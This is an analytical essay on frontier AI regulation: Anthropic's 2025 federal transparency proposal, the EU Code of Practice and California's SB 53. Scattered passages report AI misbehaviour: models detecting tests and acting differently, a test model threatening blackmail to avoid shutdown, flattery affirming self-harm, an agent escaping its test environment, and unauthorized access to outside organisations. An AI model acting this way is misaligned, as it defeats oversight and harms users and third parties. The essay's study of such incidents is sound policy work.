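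Evaluation has not matured nearly as much as the forecast required. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues called the methods "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standards for measuring how much AI increases what a person can do. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* still described evaluation as an immature field whose tests could not rule out a given harmful ability. Participants in a competition had found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests had failed to detect that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users to the point of affirming self-harm.

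The problem has become harder in one respect, because some models can now recognize a test and change their behavior in response. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it had the aims its developer intended. Aerospace is a poor comparison here, because aircraft don't detect inspections and fly differently in response. Developers also keep releasing more capable models, so researchers have to replace tests that used to be informative. If lawmakers wait for the science to settle before writing detailed rules, they may wait indefinitely.

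Nearly all developers now test for dangerous abilities, though with very different levels of rigor. The Singapore Consensus lists what an evaluation report should record, including the version of the system, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and what counts as success. A legislature could require all of that now without deciding which test is best or what score is too dangerous.

They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if companies had used them, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Amodei's forecast therefore looks about right for rules on how companies conduct and report their tests, but too optimistic for rules that set thresholds and safeguards. In June 2026, before the science had settled, Anthropic said that transparency was no longer sufficient and asked for more.

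## The proposal for a federal transparency standard, 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei publicly opposed the ban and asked for a federal transparency standard instead, and in July Anthropic published a two-page outline of one. The standard would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it would have left the quality of the frameworks almost entirely up to the developers.

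### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium was part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any rule aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. As Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* explains, Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because Senate rules limit this kind of bill to budget matters. California would have had to choose between the money and enforcing a law like SB 53. The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

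Amodei responded on June 5 with a New York Times essay, summarized in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He sympathized with the wish to avoid fifty inconsistent state laws, but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and the bill would have kept states from acting for ten without any federal plan. His main example of the danger was a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair unless he canceled a plan to shut it down.

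In his essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to make developers adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and explain how they would deal with the risks they found. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* noted that no federal law yet required any of this. Under his proposal, states could pass narrow transparency laws until a national standard replaced them.

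Amodei therefore objected only to preemption that put nothing in place of the state laws. Anthropic repeated this position later in the summer in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to a White House strategy document. The position was compatible with a deal in which Congress would override state laws and impose a federal transparency duty in return. Whether such a deal would make the public safer depends mostly on what the states would otherwise have required.

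Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the essay, told his followers on social media that leading state proposals included audits, algorithmic assessments and even criminal penalties, so the choice was between a transparency-only federal law and much more intrusive state ones. He meant this as a warning about the states, but supporters of strict rules could also read it as a reason to fear a light federal law. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the blackmail test "very contrived" and thought fifty state transparency laws might make models harder to understand, but he considered national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". Reason magazine accused Amodei of trying to keep competitors out of the market.

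The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, who was behind the Senate provision, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Cruz must therefore have voted against his own provision, so the margin overstates how many senators had opposed it from the start.

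The vote is also weak evidence that the Senate wanted the federal standard Amodei was proposing. The Republicans who rebelled were worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) adds that some feared for their states' broadband grants. These concerns are good reasons to leave states alone, but they don't imply support for a federal law on catastrophic risk.

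### What the July proposal would have required

Six days after the vote, Anthropic published its proposal. The announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), called it an interim step while governments, companies and academics worked to agree on safety standards, which could take "months to years". The details are in the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which a legislature could have used at the state, federal or international level.

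The law would apply only to the largest developers. The outline lists the measures (computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue, and research spending) without giving figures. The announcement gave two example thresholds, about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded company that had not yet sold anything.

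Each company would have to "develop and follow" a secure development framework, the proposal's name for a safety framework, before deploying a model. The framework would have to:

- name the models it applied to;
- describe how the company planned to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks;
- explain how the company could change the framework;
- name the corporate officer responsible for it;
- describe how employees could raise concerns and how the company would protect them from retaliation.

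The company would also have to confirm before each release that it had put the framework into practice, and keep old versions of the framework for at least five years.

The outline defined catastrophic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models acting autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. It left out cyberattacks, although a month earlier Amodei's essay had warned that Google's Gemini was getting close to being able to help with them.

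The company would publish the framework on its website and certify that it was complying. It would also publish a system card whenever it released a new model or added a substantial new capability to an existing one. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything whose disclosure would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as it briefly justified each omission. The outline gave officials no right to an unredacted copy, so they would normally see only what the public saw.

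Finally, the law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. Anthropic presented this partly as a protection for whistleblowers. Existing laws protect some employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, so if lying about a framework were illegal, those laws could cover an employee who exposed the lie. They would give much less protection to an employee who reported that the company was honestly following a bad framework.

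Most of this resembles the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025, but the policy goes further on nearly every subject.

| July 2025 proposal | Closest part of Anthropic's policy | What the policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the largest developers | None, since the policy binds one company | |
| Describe how the company assesses and mitigates risks | Capability and safeguards assessments | Thresholds, required safeguards, and a duty to restrict or pause if they are missing |
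| Name a responsible officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | A duty to tell the board promptly about breaches that pose material risk |
| Explain how the framework can change | Procedure for policy changes | Board approval, consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publication before a change takes effect |
| Publish the framework and certify compliance | Public policy and updates | A roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures |
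| Publish system cards at release | Model cards and summaries of test reports | An expectation of giving the government test details for models the company doesn't release publicly |
| Describe whistleblower processes and ban false statements | Anonymous reports to the officer and protection from retaliation | A route to the board if the complaint is about the officer |
| Keep the minimum standards flexible | Regular revision as evidence improves | |

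The missing thresholds matter most, because without them a framework could describe tests and safeguards without connecting the two at all.

### Keeping companies from withdrawing their disclosures

Anthropic's main reason for making transparency compulsory was that companies "could not" then withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful. This worry is reasonable, because a developer that discovers something alarming about its best model while a rival is about to release a similar one has a strong incentive to publish less. Under a voluntary system it can stop issuing system cards, and the public loses the information when it is most useful. A legal duty would remove that option, and would probably add little work for companies that already publish these documents.

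But the law would only have guaranteed that companies kept publishing something. A company could replace a detailed framework with a vague one as long as it followed its own procedure for changes, which could leave the decision to the chief executive. Researchers would notice and could complain, but the company would not have to give advance notice or explain why it had weakened its promises.

### A weak framework, followed exactly

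Suppose the imaginary company that tests for biological weapons risk with a short multiple-choice quiz has $3 billion in annual revenue, so the law clearly applies. Its framework covers every required subject. It describes the quiz, promises "appropriate measures" if a model scores very high, names an officer and gives employees a complaints address. The company runs the quiz on its new model, publishes the score in a system card, certifies that it followed the framework, and releases the model. A month later, outside biologists show that the model can guide novices through several difficult steps in making a weapon.

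The attorney general can read the framework and the system card and publicly criticize both, but the outline provides no power to order a better test, send in an auditor or take the model off the market. The best legal argument against the company is probably that a framework has to set out how it mitigates "unreasonable" risks, and that this one doesn't really do so. But the outline requires the company to describe its plan, and the company has described one. To rule against the company, a court would have to find a safety standard in a text that Anthropic said deliberately avoided being "heavily prescriptive".

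The company doesn't have to report what the biologists found, because the outline doesn't require incident reports and the next system card is due only when the company releases another model or adds a substantial capability. If the company tells journalists that the model is perfectly safe, the ban on false statements may not apply, because it covers statements about compliance with the framework and the company did comply.

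The state is in a stronger position if the company skips the quiz, because the company must then either certify something untrue or admit that it did not follow its framework. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for a "material violation", but the company would first have 30 days to fix it. Running a quiz takes an afternoon, so a company that got caught could probably avoid any penalty. It is unclear from the outline whether the 30 days would also apply to a deliberate lie. If they did, a company could certify tests it had never run and run them only if it was caught, which would make the proposal's central prohibition very weak.

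### What Anthropic had dropped since October 2024

Anthropic had warned of this problem nine months earlier, in its October post asking for incentives as well as transparency. The July proposal kept that post's public frameworks, published test results and narrow focus. It dropped the post's transparency requirement that companies describe their capability thresholds and the safeguards these would trigger. It relied on self-certification, penalties for lying, and employees willing to report lies, rather than a mechanism to verify what companies said. These measures deter fraud but do little about honest mistakes, such as a badly designed test that everyone in the company believes in.

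Anthropic dropped nearly all the incentives for good policies from its July 2025 outline. In October it had suggested that regulators could compare companies' policies and hold a company to account if its policy was clearly worse than the others. The deterrence model of July 2024 would have made a poor framework count against a company in court after a disaster. The outline included neither, though it left existing liability law alone, and victims could presumably use a published framework as evidence. It kept only one item from the October list, which was that the law would name the threats a framework had to address.

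Anthropic justified the lighter approach with its usual argument that the science is immature, and added that evaluation methods go out of date within months. These reasons don't explain why the company also gave up comparison between companies and liability for unreasonable practices, since both can change as practices improve.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in June 2026, after he had decided that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that measures like transparency laws had "felt like all that was possible". He also wrote that transparency had been the right approach at the time, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take and a premature law might have missed the important ones. The first reason suggests that Anthropic would have liked a stronger law in 2025, and the second that it would have rejected one. Both probably played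 a part, but the July announcement gave only the second, so a legislator who might have supported stricter rules would not have learned from it that Anthropic was settling for less.

His account also makes the 2025 approach sound somewhat stronger than the federal proposal was. He included reporting critical safety incidents among the things developers should have had to do, a requirement in California's SB 53 but not in Anthropic's July outline.

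### Reactions and the renewed request in December

Early reactions focused on how little the proposal demanded. Axios described transparency as a "light-touch" approach and noted that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules. *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), in the newsletter Last Week in AI Policy, called the proposal "very light on detail" but acknowledged that this was deliberate. It also described the proposal as an attempt by Anthropic to influence policy more widely.

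When the White House published its AI Action Plan later in July, Anthropic praised the plan's support for safety research and government testing of models, but said it would have liked more on transparency. Congress did not pass a transparency standard that year. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), published in October, Amodei still offered to work with both parties on a federal standard. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

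The July proposal was modest, yet it still did not lead to a federal law in 2025. That weakens the case for asking for so little, although a stronger proposal may not have done any better and, with this administration, might well have done worse. A proposal that is unlikely to become law soon can still influence what legislators consider reasonable, and with this one Anthropic told them that a leading safety-minded developer thought disclosure was enough for now.

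On December 19, two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the framework it would use to comply with the law and repeated its call for a federal transparency standard. It was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified, and wanted Congress to do the same nationwide.

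The one important change to the federal request was that companies would now break the law if they punished employees for raising concerns about violations. The July outline had only required companies to describe their protections against retaliation. The tenets were otherwise nearly the same, and in some respects they now lagged behind both California law and Anthropic's own practice. Anthropic's new compliance framework covered cyberattacks, but the federal tenets still listed only weapons and misaligned autonomy. Anthropic also praised SB 53's incident reporting rules but did not add any to its federal request. If Congress had enacted the tenets as written and overridden state law, as Amodei had suggested in June, developers in California would have had fewer duties than before.

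## Company safety frameworks in the EU Code of Practice

On July 10, 2025, three days after Anthropic published its outline for an American transparency law, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that also relies on safety frameworks but sets much stricter requirements for them. Companies that sign must define measurable levels of risk, let outsiders test their models, send a regulator unredacted reports, and hold back any model whose risks they can't justify. Anthropic announced on July 21 that it would sign.

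### The law behind the Code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in Europe. This category is meant for the most capable models of their time, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other attacks. The article does not mention safety frameworks.

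The independent experts who wrote the Code made frameworks the way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. A company that refuses to sign still has every duty in the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

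Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security is specific to models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

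### The framework and the risks it covers

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company starts by writing a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The framework has to explain when the company will test a model during development, which risk levels it has defined, what safeguards each level triggers, who is responsible, and how the company can change the framework. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy already covered all these subjects. The Code adds a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached.

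The Code also requires a company to send the regulator, the AI Office, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of the framework's approval. The same applies to every update, which must include a log of what changed and why. At least once a year, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and record any breaches, whereas Anthropic disclosed its own late evaluations in 2024 voluntarily.

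The company then identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The Code also requires companies that sign it to look for other risks, including risks to privacy, democracy and fundamental rights. Anthropic's 2024 policy had thresholds only for weapons and AI research.

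For each risk, the company develops scenarios, runs tests at least as good as the state of the art, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. These estimates partly address Simeon Campos's complaint that Anthropic's policy put no numbers on its risks. But the Code also accepts verbal estimates such as "moderate", so a company can comply without making clear to outsiders how large it thinks a risk is.

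### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The company next sorts risks into tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers get around its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not proceed with development, release or use until it has fixed the problem. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

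This is the central mechanism of a scaling policy. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but the Code has no such exception. The Code also requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to have conditions for halting development, which some company policies lack.

The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. If the AI Office thinks a company's limit is too high, it has to find fault with the company's reasoning, so the rule's strength depends on how well officials assess these justifications. A government could have set the limit itself, as American nuclear regulators do for core damage.

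Under the Code, safeguards against misuse must withstand people who are trying to defeat them. Its examples include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, like Anthropic's classifiers, and gradual release to vetted users. A company's security plans must at least cover an attack by the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which is fairly close to Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. The Code also covers threats from insiders, including senior managers and the AI models themselves. It lists specific measures, such as encrypting model weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them, but a company can substitute others that achieve the same goal.

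### Reports, outside testers and incidents

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report resembles a system card but contains much more, including a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company can redact the report only if national security law requires it. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

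The code requires companies to disclose less to the public than to regulators. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. Anthropic's July proposal for the United States was almost the reverse, because it would have required publication but given officials no right to see the unredacted text.

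The Code separates the people within a company who create risks from those who check them. A company can comply by putting an executive who doesn't also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions.

Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. They can't depend financially on the company, and they need proper access, including to versions with few safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. If a company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, it can go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, other outside researchers get free access, and the company can't retaliate against them for publishing what they find,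 provided they follow certain rules. The California working group had recommended similar protection a month earlier.

Finally, the company has to report serious incidents. The deadline runs from when it learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
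- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of fundamental rights protections.

For a stolen model, this deadline is longer than the 72 hours in SB 1047 but much shorter than the 15 days Anthropic had requested in California.

The imaginary company that tests for biological weapons risk with a short quiz would find it very hard to comply with the Code. Its quiz is not a state-of-the-art test, and its threshold doesn't cover help for novices, although the Code's definition of the risk includes making weapons significantly easier for malicious people to obtain. Outside evaluators would probably discover that the model helps novices, and the AI Office would see their report. But the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It could submit its paperwork and start selling the model the same day, so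 officials would have to review the paperwork after the release.

### How much came from company policies

When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the Code's frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". The drafters did not say this, and their final text mentions no company's policy, though it does mention a report by RAND, an American research organization, on securing model weights. The drafters attributed the choice of the four compulsory risks partly to "international approaches". In their closing statement, the chairs credited several rounds of feedback from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. Before the last round, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the recent changes in its introduction as streamlining, clarifying, simplifying and adding essential details.

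The record shows that developers commented on the Code, but not that the drafters modeled it on any particular company's policy. Still, the Code resembles company scaling policies too closely for this to be an accident. Article 55 contains no capability tiers, safeguards tied to each tier, or decision not to proceed when safeguards fall short, which were the most distinctive features of scaling policies by 2024. Sixteen companies had also promised much the same things in Seoul before the drafting began. The drafters very probably borrowed the basic design from this shared practice, but it is much harder to say how much of it came from Anthropic rather than from METR or OpenAI.

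METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on common features of company policies. It shows that one document can serve as both a company safety policy and a framework under the Code. But because METR wrote it after the Code, it isn't evidence of where the Code's drafters got their ideas.

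Other parts have different origins. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces the rules on internal responsibilities to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The overall approach also resembles that of *From Principles to Rules*, the 2024 paper that recommended broad principles under close supervision. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter, so direct influence is plausible, though again the drafters didn't claim it.

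Company practice will continue to matter because of how the Code defines its standards. The Code defines "best practice" as the method that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. If one developer invents a better test for biological weapons risk, its rivals may soon have to match it. METR and Evan Hubinger had hoped for a process much like this in 2023, but driven by peer pressure rather than a legal duty. If developers all relaxed their standards together, they could lower what counts as best practice, although the reference to the state of the art limits how far it could fall.

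### Who signed

Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that "flexible safety standards" could protect innovation. It noted that it had revised its own policy several times, and that the industry was still developing ways to assess the risks the Code lists. It also cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. It did not mention compulsory outside tests or incident deadlines.

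Oddly, Anthropic accepted those duties in Europe two weeks after leaving them out of its proposal to Congress. The most likely explanation is that the AI Act already bound the company, so it was choosing only how to comply, whereas in Washington it was choosing what to ask for. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it wanted rules this strict, but good evidence that it thought it could follow them. That makes it harder to argue that developers can't yet comply with requirements beyond transparency.

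The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Mistral had promised a safety framework but was overdue in publishing it. If any of its models count as having systemic risk, the Code comes close to obliging it to keep that promise. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

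Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties (PPC Land, 2025), but the Code may still influence the company. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Officials who judge Meta's alternative methods will probably compare them with that chapter.

### The complaint about industry access

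Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large AI companies had privileged access to the drafters and used it to weaken the text. The companies had attended separate workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups mostly had to make their case in large meetings and written comments. The Commission's reason for the workshops was that AI companies would have to follow the Code. In their closing statement, the chairs did not discuss the accusation directly. They said only that they had used feedback from all sides and made "difficult trade-offs", without explaining what they had given up.

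Some evidence suggests that the text moved in the industry's direction. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google thanked the Commission for the chance to comment and said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first. It still feared that the Code would slow AI in Europe. Google did not say which changes it meant, so they may have weakened protection or just removed pointless work.

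Some features of the final text suit developers, such as the limited duty to publish and the freedom to define acceptable risk. But the text also kept outside testing, short deadlines for reporting incidents and unredacted reports to a regulator. If the companies used their access to push for a transparency mandate like the one Anthropic proposed to Congress, they largely failed. The complaint about the process is stronger than the complaint about the outcome, because the public has good reason to be suspicious when a company helps write its own rules in private sessions, even if the rules turn out well.

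### Enforcement in late 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. If the imaginary company with the quiz had $3 billion in revenue, it would risk a fine of up to $90 million even if it had harmed no one. The final version of SB 1047 would rarely have allowed a fine without harm.

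The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in total, with higher pay and a team of recruiters to attract experts from AI companies. Anthropic's 2024 objection that officials lack technical experience is serious here because so much of the Code depends on their judgment.

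Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

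The Act may not cover these cases. Both happened during tests, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Code is broader, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the AI Office enforces the Act, and a voluntary Code probably can't expand what the Act allows the Office to punish. This gap is serious because a model that can break out of a test can do harm before its release.

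In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from several organizations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' self-reporting. They wanted the EU to become able to check companies' claims and, if necessary, to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

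There is little sign yet that enforcement has changed the frameworks. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but a company can write such an account without changing its practices. The answers to the Commission's November questions would be better evidence, especially if officials compared them with the unredacted frameworks from before the incidents.

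## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, two months after Anthropic agreed to sign the European Code of Practice. The California law requires much less than the Code. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write it themselves and don't have to let outsiders test their models. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois added yearly audits.

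### What the law requires

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than SB 1047 defined critical harm. In the text reproduced by AGORA, it means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
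- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

In the earlier example, criminals follow a model's instructions and shut down part of California's electricity grid, causing $600 million in damage. If the blackout kills or injures no more than 50 people, this attack falls outside the definition both because the damage is too small and because people carried it out.

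SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's languages and intended uses. The developer also has to report critical safety incidents, respect the law's whistleblower protections and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The remaining duties and the civil penalty apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would be breaking the law, but the state could not fine it under SB 53.

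A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them;
- applying safeguards based on the test results;
- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
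- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry all this out;
- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company has to describe its approach to each subject but doesn't have to meet a standard, so a developer that never uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

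When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, how far third parties were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report. For models it uses internally, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, but they are still valuable because a company may use its most capable model for months before the public hears of it.

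The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

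Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger either deadline if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. So an engineer who works on these risks can report a dangerous flaw in the company's framework when the company is following it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person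 who reports a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The protections don't cover contractors, and other employees can rely only on California's general whistleblower law.

### Breaking a framework and changing one

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer fails to comply, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Unlike Anthropic's July 2025 federal outline, SB 53 doesn't give the developer a period to fix a violation and avoid the penalty.

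The company can change the framework at any time. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", set any standard for the justification, or require advance notice or approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework.

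Suppose a developer with $3 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework to test each model for biological weapons risk with supervised laboratory tasks. Those tests would delay its next model by two months, and the company would rather use a short multiple-choice quiz. If it skips the laboratory tests, it violates its framework and risks a $1 million penalty, about 0.03% of its revenue. The delay would probably cost far more. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could be fined up to $90 million.

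The company can also avoid the penalty by replacing the laboratory tests with the quiz in its framework on Monday and releasing the model on Tuesday. It then seems to have until the following month to publish the new framework and explain the change. The report it publishes on Tuesday has to summarize the risk assessment, so an attentive reader may notice the quiz. The Attorney General could argue that a company can't rely on a framework it hasn't published, but the law's text doesn't clearly support this.

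### What the legislature removed

For most of the summer, SB 53 was stricter than the version that passed. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned the bill into a transparency measure based on the recommendations of Newsom's working group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed what the legislature had cut to satisfy opponents, much of it in amendments dated September 5.

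| Subject | Earlier version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees who manage critical risks |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
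| Updating who the law covers | The Attorney General could change the definition of a covered developer | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |

The committee noted that the working group had emphasized independent evaluation and that the bill would now give outside testers and auditors no whistleblower protection. Newsom conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

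The final text matched several requests that Anthropic had made in 2024 and the legislature had refused at the time. It allowed 15 days for incident reports, left out contractors, required no checks on cloud customers, and dropped the open-ended category of "other grave harms". Anthropic had also wanted the state to be able to act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The final text allowed suits on grounds close to the first two, but not on the third.

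SB 53 also omitted the other half of Anthropic's 2024 plan, the rule that a poor framework would count against a developer in court after a catastrophe. Existing liability law still applies, but companies kept some freedom that they would have lost under Anthropic's proposal.

None of this shows that Anthropic wrote the cuts. The committee attributed them to opponents of the bill, and Anthropic was a supporter.

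### The endorsement and the opposition

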